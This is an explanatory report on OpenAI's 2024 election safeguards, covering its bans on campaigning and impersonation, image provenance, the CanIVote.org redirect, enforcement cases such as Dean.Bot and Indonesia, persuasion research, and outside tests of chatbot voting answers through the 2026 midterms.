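# OpenAI's 2024 election safeguards: what was promised in January and how it fared

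## What OpenAI promised in January 2024

On 15 January 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, published a post titled *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. The company explained which political uses of its products it forbade, how it would mark AI-made images, and where ChatGPT would send Americans who asked how to vote.

More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024, the first large election year since generative AI had come into wide use. Deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, videos or recordings that falsely show a real person saying or doing something, had already reached voters. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, that days before an election in Slovakia, fake recordings imitated a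 liberal candidate discussing plans to raise the price of beer and rig the vote. People shared them as real before fact-checkers could debunk them. About a week after OpenAI's post, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, so American AI companies largely set their own rules.

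### The promises

The main promises appear below in the order of the post. A promise is marked "existing" if OpenAI described it as already in force ("we don't allow") and "new" if OpenAI described it as under way or still to come ("will direct").

- OpenAI would work to prevent large-scale influence operations, with threat-intelligence staff on its election team. Existing.
- DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Existing.
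- Nobody could build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. Existing.
- Nobody could build chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as local governments. Existing.
- Nobody could build applications that deter people from voting, for example by misstating who may vote and when, or by claiming that a vote is meaningless. Existing.
- Images from DALL·E 3, the current version of the generator, would carry a signed record of their origin under an industry standard, C2PA. New.
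- Journalists, platforms and researchers would get to try a tool for detecting DALL·E images. New, and still in internal testing.
- ChatGPT would direct users in the United States to CanIVote.org, the voting-information site of the National Association of Secretaries of State, when they asked certain procedural questions such as where to vote. New.

OpenAI's ban on campaigning was provisional. The company was still studying how well its tools worked for personalised persuasion, and the ban would hold "until we know more". It forbade people to build applications for campaigning, which leaves it unclear whether a campaign worker could ask ChatGPT for a leaflet. By September 2024 OpenAI was describing its policies more broadly. In its statement for the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, a page on which the signers of an industry pact reported on their work, OpenAI wrote that it prohibited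 the use of its tools for political campaigning, and did not mention building applications.

The C2PA promise is harder to date than the others. In the post as it now stands OpenAI uses the past tense ("we implemented"), and OpenAI already had that wording on its site after an update in May 2024. But 

DT Next, an Indian news outlet, covered the post at the time and said OpenAI was planning to mark DALL·E images. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in late May that the company had added the C2PA data "earlier this year". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI reworded the sentence after finishing the work, so C2PA belongs with the new promises.

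C2PA is a standard for recording where an image came from and which tool made or changed it. It is named after the group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that follows the standard attaches this information to the file and signs it cryptographically, so that a website or a reader with the right tool can check it. The record travels with the file, but a person can remove it. OpenAI acknowledged this in a January 2025 email and added that nobody can easily fake or alter the record.

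The detection tool examines the image itself and estimates how likely it is that DALL·E 3 made it, so it does not need such a record. In OpenAI's internal tests, according to Makanju (2024), the tool still worked after someone had compressed or cropped an image or changed its colour saturation. Other changes could reduce its accuracy, and it was less reliable at telling DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI models.

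OpenAI set no targets for these promises. It gave no error rate for the image refusals and no share of voting questions that ChatGPT would redirect. It gave no start date for the redirect or the detection tool, saying only that testers would get the tool "soon", and it did not provide for an outside audit. The phrase "certain procedural election related questions" let OpenAI decide which questions counted. This vagueness makes the promises hard to break in any strict sense, and later judgements of them depend heavily on how each critic interpreted them.

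Another gap was that OpenAI's specific commitments on AI-made media concerned images, while the Slovak and New Hampshire fakes were both audio recordings. OpenAI had a model that could create custom voices, Voice Engine, but had not released it to the public. In May 2024 slides, OpenAI presented such limits as a safeguard: only researchers could use Voice Engine, ChatGPT users could choose only from preset voices, and the video generator Sora was not yet public.

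### How the safeguards work

The bans on campaigning, impersonation and voter deterrence are part of OpenAI's usage policies, which set rules for users and developers. A developer who ignores the policies may still be able to build a forbidden chatbot. OpenAI enforces the bans after its monitoring systems or another user's report reveals the chatbot, so how well they work depends on how widely the company looks for violations and how quickly it acts.

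OpenAI builds the image refusals, the C2PA data and the redirect to CanIVote.org into the product. They take effect when a user makes a request, whatever the user intends. Outsiders can test them fairly easily by asking ChatGPT where to vote or requesting a picture of a candidate. Their coverage can have gaps, since a filter that catches a politician's name may miss a description of the same politician.

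A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A single request from one of its operators, such as to translate a comment or draft a headline, may look like anyone else's, so OpenAI's investigators have to work out which accounts belong together before they can close them. Outsiders depend a good deal on OpenAI's threat reports because only the company has the account data.

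The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) uses a similar division into policy, product and enforcement. It urges developers to use all three together, which seems right because they fail in different ways.

### ChatGPT, the API and custom GPTs

The safeguards a voter encounters also depend on the product. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app, so the company controls what surrounds the model there, including the links shown to users. OpenAI's API lets developers build its models into their own products. A developer's program sends text to the model and displays the reply under the developer's name, perhaps on a newspaper's or shop's website. The person typing may not know that OpenAI is involved.

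A custom GPT, which falls between the two, is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose and can share through OpenAI's GPT Store. Makanju's examples were GPTs that help users write code or choose a weekend hike. Making one takes far less work than building a product on the API. A custom GPT that speaks as a candidate would break the impersonation rule on OpenAI's own platform. In January the company said users could report such violations with a button.

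The usage policies apply to both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI also added C2PA data to DALL·E 3 images in both, according to its statement for the AI Elections Accord page. But it promised the redirect to CanIVote.org only for ChatGPT. Testing a model with voting questions through the API shows how accurate its own answers are, which matters to anyone using a product built on it, but cannot show whether ChatGPT sent voters to the official site. This distinction is central to disputes over later tests.

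### Three updates

OpenAI added to the post three times in 2024. On 14 May it announced that researchers were getting early access to the detection tool and that it had joined the steering committee of C2PA. ChatGPT also began sending people who asked about voting in the European Parliament election to the Parliament's official site. OpenAI also used the update to endorse the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would ban deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates in political advertising.

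In its 31 October update, OpenAI said that from 5 November ChatGPT would encourage people who asked about election results to check news agencies or their state or local election board. On 8 November, three days after the US vote, OpenAI published its first counts of redirects and image refusals, along with its account of influence operations. It also said it had worked to keep ChatGPT from expressing political preferences or recommending candidates, even when users asked directly, a safeguard it had not listed in January.

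### The AI Elections Accord and its review

A month after the January post, on 16 February 2024, OpenAI and 19 other companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. The number of signatories later grew to 27, according to the conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. The accord is a voluntary agreement with eight commitments on deceptive AI election content. Its signatories promised to take "reasonable precautions", chiefly by detecting and labelling such content, but did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. O'Brien and Swenson called it "largely symbolic" and thought its vagueness had probably helped attract such a varied group of companies. It nevertheless added to OpenAI's January commitments, as the company now also pledged to assess its models for election risks and to be transparent with the public about its efforts.

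On 13 February 2025, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, which examined how the accord's signers had done. The companies had had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, the accord's progress page in September, and a request from the Center in December. OpenAI was one of only six that responded each time.

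The Center's staff rated each reply against each commitment. They assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside information, according to their appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). They counted a commitment as "met" if a company described enough specific actions, roughly most of the accord's examples. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025) rated OpenAI's replies as follows.

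| Commitment | Letter to Warner, May 2024 | Progress page, September 2024 | Email to the Center, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risk | Met | Met | Met |
| Assess models for election risks | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Detect the spread of deceptive content | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Respond to deceptive content | Met | Met | Partially met |
| Work with other companies | Met | Partially met | Met |
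| Be transparent to the public | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Engage civil society and experts | Met | Met | Met |
| Educate the public | Met | Met | Met |

The Center calculated each company's overall score using the best of its three ratings on each commitment. OpenAI was therefore rated "met" on all eight, although none of its individual replies had achieved this. Only Google had the same overall result.

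Some of these ratings rest on thin evidence. OpenAI satisfied the commitment to assess its models only with its last reply, which described general red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The risks it named included cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and "societal harms", but the email described no test aimed at election deception. The Center rated Meta only "partially met" on the same commitment because Meta had given no election-related examples of its red-teaming, so OpenAI's rating looks generous by comparison. The "met" for detecting the spread of deceptive content is weaker still, because the Center credited OpenAI with a channel for disclosing security vulnerabilities and with automatic rejection of forbidden prompts, neither of which would find a fake that was already circulating.

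Brennan Center for Justice staff acknowledged that outsiders often could not verify companies' progress, even where the companies reported substantial gains. The signers had not agreed on common measures, and the accord gave independent groups no way to audit the companies. The Center recommended that any future accord include audits, paid for from a common fund and supervised by independent experts. OpenAI's full marks are best read as a measure of how much it reported, which was more than most signers did, and are little evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

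The accord's formal title ties it to the 2024 elections. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026), an American nonprofit concerned with election technology, published an open letter from a coalition asking technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and issue periodic transparency reports.

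## The bans on campaign tools and on impersonating candidates

OpenAI banned campaign tools as a stopgap while it studied personalised persuasion. It banned chatbots that pose as candidates because, it said, people "want to know and trust" that they are dealing with a real person, business or government. Research on persuasion could in principle settle whether the campaign ban is justified, but it would not affect the case against impersonation, which rests on honesty.

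OpenAI's usage policies, updated on 10 January, went further than the post. As quoted by Mozilla (2024), they banned political campaigning in general, including campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". That wording covered even a single leaflet written by ChatGPT and aimed at pensioners.

### Dean.Bot

OpenAI's first publicly known enforcement of the campaign ban came within a week of the post. The case involved Dean.Bot, a voice chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running against President Biden for the Democratic nomination. We Deserve Better, a super PAC, paid a start-up called Delphi to build the bot with OpenAI's technology. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had started We Deserve Better. Krisiloff was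 a former chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Spectrum News. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had given the committee $1 million, according to Rappler.

Visitors to the site could talk with the bot in real time. A notice told them that it was an AI voice bot that sounded like Phillips and drew on his ideas, and that it might say things that were wrong.

Krisiloff told The Washington Post on Thursday 18 January that, after it asked him about OpenAI's rules, he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source technology. The Post ran an article noting that OpenAI banned campaign uses. Late on Friday 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched the bot off. According to the Post, OpenAI suspended the account in response to the article.

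OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its rules against campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. Delphi replied on the Sunday that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed a political committee to clone the candidate it supported. It apologised and barred political organisations from its own platform. The public record does not establish which account is correct. Krisiloff's request shows that the super PAC knew of the problem by Thursday, but it is little evidence of what Delphi knew when it built the bot.

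The case left the impersonation rule largely untested. The notice on the site met OpenAI's stated concern, since visitors could see they were not talking to Phillips, but the bot broke the campaign ban even if it fooled no one. OpenAI's statement also added a condition, "without consent", that was not in the January post.

According to Krisiloff, the rebuilt bot stayed online until Friday night, so it may no longer have been using OpenAI's model when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. The suspension still got the bot taken down, presumably because Delphi wanted the account for other business. A developer that didn't need an OpenAI account could have kept the bot running.

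### Indonesia

Indonesia, which held its general election on 14 February, was a much larger test. In Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024), nine senior campaign staffers said that OpenAI's technology powered many of the AI tools in use. All three presidential camps had one:

- Prabowo Subianto, who was leading in the polls, had a platform on which 15,000 volunteers could track opinion online and share AI-made art. Its coordinator said it ran on OpenAI technology and in-house software.
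- Anies Baswedan's campaign had a WhatsApp chatbot, powered by OpenAI, that answered questions about his policies.
- Ganjar Pranowo's campaign used OpenAI technology in a dashboard that predicted talking points and sent alerts about the candidate on social media.

In the legislative races, candidates could use Pemilu.AI, an app by the political consultant Yose Rizal. It combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write speeches, slogans and posts tailored to a constituency. Candidates entered their priorities and chose how to come across, most often as "humble" and "religious". Rizal said he had sold the app's services to 700 legislative candidates, a figure Reuters could not confirm.

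OpenAI told Reuters that it was investigating the tools and that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its technology being used in the election. That seems to contradict what Rizal and Prabowo's coordinator said on the record. Either man may have exaggerated, since a vendor benefits from saying it uses the best-known model. Or OpenAI's review may have missed the use. Microsoft hosted Pemilu.AI on its Azure cloud, and if the app also reached GPT-4 through Azure, OpenAI may have had few records of its own to search.

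Rizal argued that Pemilu.AI did not create campaigns and only supported candidates' decisions. Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, treated this as a difficult call for OpenAI. The call is much easier under the usage policies than under the January post's ban on "applications for political campaigning" alone, because an app that writes slogans for one constituency's voters is producing the targeted campaign material that the policies ban.

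Duffy's broader doubt is more persuasive. She argued that no digital platform has ever enforced its policies equitably across the world, so a global ban creates expectations that the company cannot meet. Glenn Ellingson, a former integrity engineer at Meta, gave Biddle part of the reason in *When AI brings ‘ugly things’ to democracy*: it is "maybe impractically expensive" for a global company to know every smaller country and every local race well. Competition also weakens a ban. Rizal was already trying a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's models, and Google told Reuters that its only restriction on campaign use of its Bard chatbot was a ban on misinformation.

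### Refusing requests and closing accounts

OpenAI could enforce the campaign ban by training its models to refuse campaign work or by finding and closing the accounts responsible. On 15 January, the day of OpenAI's post, Mozilla tested whether ChatGPT would refuse. Its researcher used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to request ads on the US election tailored to several kinds of voter. ChatGPT produced them in about five minutes, and the researcher didn't need any tricks to avoid a refusal.

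Mozilla concluded that OpenAI did not appear to be enforcing its policies, but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that the model did not refuse this kind of request. Although OpenAI had taken no action against the account when Mozilla published, a monitoring system would be unlikely to flag a handful of ads from one subscriber, and closing a researcher's account would have been weak evidence that enforcement was working.

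Before India's 2024 general election, a reporter for BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, searched OpenAI's GPT Store for custom GPTs about the election and asked them for campaign material. BOOM identified at least eight that it believed broke the rules. Election Pundit produced four advertising concepts in which the ruling party, the BJP, mocked the opposition alliance. ElectionGPT drafted a campaign for the opposition, with hashtags attacking the government's handling of the pandemic. Fraud Kejri spoke as Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, and made fun of him. BOOM did not say how many bots it had examined, so the share that broke the rules can't be calculated.

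After BOOM contacted OpenAI, the company removed Fraud Kejri and said it had taken down the GPTs that violated its policies on impersonation and campaigning. A week after the first test, ElectionGPT responded to a similar request with a statement about staying neutral. Either OpenAI or the bot's maker had evidently changed something, so at least a particular bot could be made to refuse.

A general refusal would also block students and satirists, whose requests for a speech praising a party's record could look the same as a campaign's. Acting on accounts lets OpenAI consider who is asking and on what scale, but somebody has to notice the account first. That should have been fairly easy in OpenAI's own GPT Store, where the bots were public and had names like ElectionGPT.

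In both the Dean.Bot and GPT Store cases, OpenAI acted after journalists had asked questions or published stories. Biddle asked what the company did besides respond to the press, and a spokesperson said it used "automated systems and human review" to find violations on the API. That may well be true, but the election figures OpenAI published in November 2024 did not include how many campaign tools or impersonating chatbots it had shut down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cases in the press were most of its enforcement or a small part.

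### What OpenAI and others learned about persuasion

OpenAI already had a process for studying persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests new models for dangerous abilities. The first version listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed.

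*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the change meant OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, founder of the deepfake-detection group TrueMedia, called this a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher unconnected with OpenAI found it reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than, say, a chemical attack.

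The severity threshold was probably the deciding factor, since even a manipulated election would rarely cause harm of that kind directly. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker argument, because academic researchers were measuring the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models on thousands of people that same spring.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying among the ways it would now deal with persuasion. This is somewhat circular, since OpenAI had introduced the ban because it did not know enough about persuasion, and was now using it as part of its case for testing less. OpenAI did say that it would continue to study persuasion outside the framework.

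Much of the missing knowledge came from others, including two large sets of experiments published in Nature and Science in December 2025. In the Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. More than 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, exchanging three rounds of messages with a model that tailored its arguments to their stated preferences. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

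Opponents moved more than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reported that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison is inexact, because a three-point rise in how warmly people rate a candidate does not mean three voters in a hundred changed sides.

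The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was about policy issues. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political questions. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move it by 15.9 points, but that nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

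Three of their results bear directly on OpenAI's rule:

- Personalisation, the thing OpenAI said it was worried about, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point under any method. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better.
- Conversation beat a written message. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in dialogue than through a 200-word text, a gap of 2.94 points. By implication the text alone still moved readers by about 7 points.
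- Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, although the researchers took them to be the same size. They estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. The newer version also made substantially more inaccurate claims.

The comparison of GPT-4o versions makes the April 2025 decision look worse. OpenAI's further training had apparently made a model markedly more persuasive between releases, intentionally or not, and pre-release testing is the natural way to catch such a change.

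Campaigns could not count on effects of this size. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that they had volunteered. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey. A campaign has to find voters willing to talk to its bot, while rivals and the news also influence them.

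A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. The advantage seems to come from how much relevant material a model can produce within seconds.

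The experiments give OpenAI good reason to keep campaign chatbots away from voters, but less reason to single out personalised material. They also show that a ban by one company has limited reach. After training aimed at persuasion, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The campaign rule in 2026

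OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning for the 2026 US midterm elections but defined what it covers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still forbid political campaigning and lobbying. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated OpenAI help page, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restriction applies to every user, including people with no link to a campaign.

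| Use | Usage policies, January 2024 | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot for voters | Barred | Barred |
| Messages tailored to groups of voters | Barred | Barred, even if a person reviews each one |
| Choosing which voter gets which message | Not mentioned in the campaign rule | Barred |
| Drafting a speech for a person to deliver | Barred on a literal reading | Allowed |
| Internal planning, research and memos | Unclear | Allowed |

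OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, also allowed campaigns to use its tools for "everyday writing" and translation. It barred political ads from OpenAI's platform, which by then carried advertising.

This ban is narrower than the one in the 2024 usage policies, since OpenAI now permits speechwriting, which is ordinarily understood as campaigning. Compared with the January 2024 post, which mentioned only building applications, the new text is mostly a clarification and is stricter in places. Dean.Bot, Anies's WhatsApp chatbot and the ads Mozilla generated would still break the rules. Ganjar's dashboard would probably be acceptable as internal analysis. Pemilu.AI would be only partly allowed, because a candidate may get help with a speech but not with social media posts tailored to a constituency.

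The word "scaled" remains vague. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as scaled, and its examples of forbidden uses include creating campaign emails and posts, which many people would call everyday writing. A volunteer who drafts one email to a local mailing list cannot be sure whether the ban applies.

OpenAI has also changed its reason for the ban, which in 2024 it tied to a question that research could answer. It now says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. No experiment can show that society has finished adapting, so OpenAI alone will decide when the ban has served its purpose.

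The impersonation rule now gives more weight to consent. The current policies forbid impersonation generally, and also forbid using a person's likeness or voice without permission in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A clearly labelled clone authorised by the candidate might satisfy the likeness clause, but the separate ban on public-facing campaign chatbots would still prohibit it.

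Enforcement is as hard to judge from outside as it was in 2024. In September 2026, Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relayed a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. The Post took this as a sign that campaigns were courting voters with AI despite the companies' limits. A subscription proves little by itself because OpenAI now permits so much campaign work, and only OpenAI can see what the candidates typed. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company had opened an election "war room" days before the vote to watch for violations of its terms.

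## Answers about voting, and images of candidates

Outsiders could check the safeguards on voting answers and images more easily than the campaign ban. Journalists and researchers started testing OpenAI's models within days of the January 2024 post. They documented voting answers much more fully than images.

### The redirect and its first tests

CanIVote.org directs visitors to the websites of their state and local election officials. The reason to send people there is that a language model is trained on text gathered months or years earlier, while deadlines and polling places change between elections and differ between states. The European Parliament's site, elections.europa.eu, served the same purpose for voters in the EU. OpenAI did not say in either case whether the referral would replace ChatGPT's own answer or appear beside it, which matters because a link beside a wrong answer helps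 only the people who follow it.

On 25 January, ten days after the post, more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists put 26 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports the results for a joint project of the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study. The questions included where to vote in a given postcode and how to register in Nevada. Small teams, most of which included an election official, checked the answers and voted on whether each was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

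The teams, by majority, judged half of the 130 answers inaccurate. GPT-4 was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but the teams still found 19 per cent of its answers inaccurate and 15 per cent harmful, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024). GPT-4 answered only 26 questions, so five answers were judged inaccurate and four harmful, and one different verdict would have changed either figure by almost four points. The testers could also see which model had produced each answer.

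GPT-4's mistakes could have kept someone from voting. It left out Nevada's same-day registration and implied that people with felony convictions there needed to get their rights restored before voting, when the state restores them automatically on release. It also said that Texas law let voters wear a MAGA hat at the polls, which is untrue when Donald Trump is on the ballot. It did better on where to vote, linking to official sources instead of listing polling places. None of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org.

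The testers had reached all five models through APIs, and Meta's spokesman said this made the analysis "meaningless" because the public uses a different product. Google made a milder version of the same complaint. OpenAI did not make it, although it had promised the referral only in ChatGPT, so leaving it out of the API answers broke no promise.

Proof News answered the objection in March by testing the chatbots themselves. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, its reporters asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, six questions they had already sent OpenAI as examples of ones its model got wrong. ChatGPT never referred them to CanIVote.org, even when they asked "Where do I vote?", which is nearly the same as the example in OpenAI's post. Meta's and Google's chatbots did what their companies had promised.

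Six questions is a small sample, but the referral failed on OpenAI's own example, so it was evidently not working in the free app. OpenAI had set no start date and could have replied that the feature was still coming, but it did not reply.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were better than the API's. It got the Texas hat rule right, but again left out same-day registration in Nevada. This partly supports the companies' complaint about API testing, but the comparison was between different models as well as different products. One of the reported improvements is also doubtful. Proof News wrote in March that the API had sent a Philadelphia voter to an unofficial site, but according to the February article, GPT-4 had recommended the county clerk's website.

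### The redirect later in 2024

The European redirect had been running for about a week when Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, tested it indirectly. Its study, *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024), used five questions about the European Parliament election, asked in ten languages on 22 and 24 May. GPT-4 got 14 of its 50 answers wrong or partly wrong, and the newer GPT-4o got 12. Both described how to vote by post in Portugal, where the researchers said no such procedure existed, and both said that Greek citizens must register, although Greece registers them automatically.

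OpenAI had added a disclaimer to election answers, but it appeared only some of the time. Democracy Reporting International concluded that the company seemed to have made no attempt to avoid electoral disinformation. That is too harsh, given the disclaimer, but the inconsistency was a fault. Google's Gemini avoided every error by refusing every question, which the group preferred. Refusing makes people look elsewhere, but it also turns away people ChatGPT would have answered correctly, about seven in ten on this test.

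Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) reported a smaller check, made on 4 and 5 June, in which GPT-4o often linked to official European sites. But when asked in Italian and in German how many members of the European Parliament the election would choose, the model gave the outgoing number, 705, instead of the correct 720. It appeared not to have searched the web either time.

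American tests that month found the same inconsistency. NBC News' *AI chatbots got questions about the 2024 election wrong* reported that ChatGPT gave a different answer each time it was asked about same-day registration in Pennsylvania. Some replies urged the user to check with election authorities, but many did not. In July, *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) found faults in 61 per cent of five models' answers about voting with a disability, including a wrong registration deadline from GPT-4. Its tests used the API, so they measured accuracy but not whether the redirect worked.

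The best evidence that the redirect was working by the autumn is OpenAI's own report that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the US election, or roughly 33,000 a day. OpenAI also reported that about 2 million responses on Election Day and the day after encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. *AI Searches on the 2024 Presidential Election Have Mixed Results* (2024), an account of Business Insider's tests on Election Day, describes ChatGPT deferring to news sites such as the AP, which is consistent with OpenAI's second claim.

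OpenAI probably repaired or launched the redirect after March, since a feature that was still broken is unlikely to have produced a million referrals. But the company did not say how many voting questions ChatGPT had received, so the redirect's success rate is unknown. A million referrals would cover about 90% of 1.1 million questions but only 20% of 5 million. OpenAI also did not say how many people followed the link.

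The redirect covered questions about procedure but not rumours. On 4 and 5 November, reporters gave the free version of ChatGPT five debunked claims, including one that Kentucky's voting machines would not let people select Trump. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* (2024) reported that ChatGPT clearly debunked none of them. Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, debunked four and declined to discuss the fifth. The difference suggests that the fault lay less in the underlying model than in what OpenAI had built around it.

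### Voting answers in 2026

OpenAI had committed to the CanIVote.org referral only through Election Day 2024. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American nonprofit States United, tested ChatGPT after that date using a free account. It found a verifiable factual error in 8.2 per cent of answers in September and October 2025, and none in January and February 2026. The second round covered three states instead of six, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but there is little doubt that accuracy improved.

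Referrals had not improved as much. In the second round, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 per cent of its answers, with a rate of 88.2 per cent when researchers asked for the nearest polling place and 33.6 per cent on everything else. States United explained that a chatbot without the voter's address has little choice but to send them to an official lookup tool. On registration or postal voting, it can write a plausible answer itself, and ChatGPT usually did so without pointing to the state's site.

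For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI provided official voting information within ChatGPT, rather than trying to send voters to an official site as it had in 2024. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local election officials, now supplies registration requirements, deadlines and polling locations, which ChatGPT displays with links to official sources. OpenAI said on 20 October that this information was available across the United States in several languages. The Associated Press supplied live vote counts for the United States and Brazil after polls closed.

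Outside groups ran three sets of tests around the time of this change. In June, before it took effect, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Their study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, covered voting in ten states, chosen because recent rule changes or disputes made outdated answers most likely there. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 again came first, with 89 per cent of its English answers accurate and complete, while the weakest model scored 61 per cent. The researchers used the API for all but Meta's chatbot and acknowledged that this could bypass safeguards in the consumer apps, so the objection of early 2024 still applies.

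They also asked all the questions in Spanish. GPT-5.5's score fell to 82 per cent, and every other model's fell further. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* found a similar gap in 2024, when 52 per cent of five models' Spanish answers contained errors, compared with 43 per cent of their English answers.

In October the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated answers to one in ten voting questions, Copilot to one in four and Claude to one in three, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

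The October result, with one in ten answers wrong or outdated, is worse than the 11 per cent failure rate that De la Fuente and her co-authors found for GPT-5.5 in June, because they also counted incomplete answers as failures. The Democracy Works data may have arrived too late to affect much of the October testing.

The Washington Post set a harder task, asking six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 of these guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, it repeated a wrong congressional district from a largely AI-generated website. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that named the wrong district least often, mainly because it usually didn't name a district at all.

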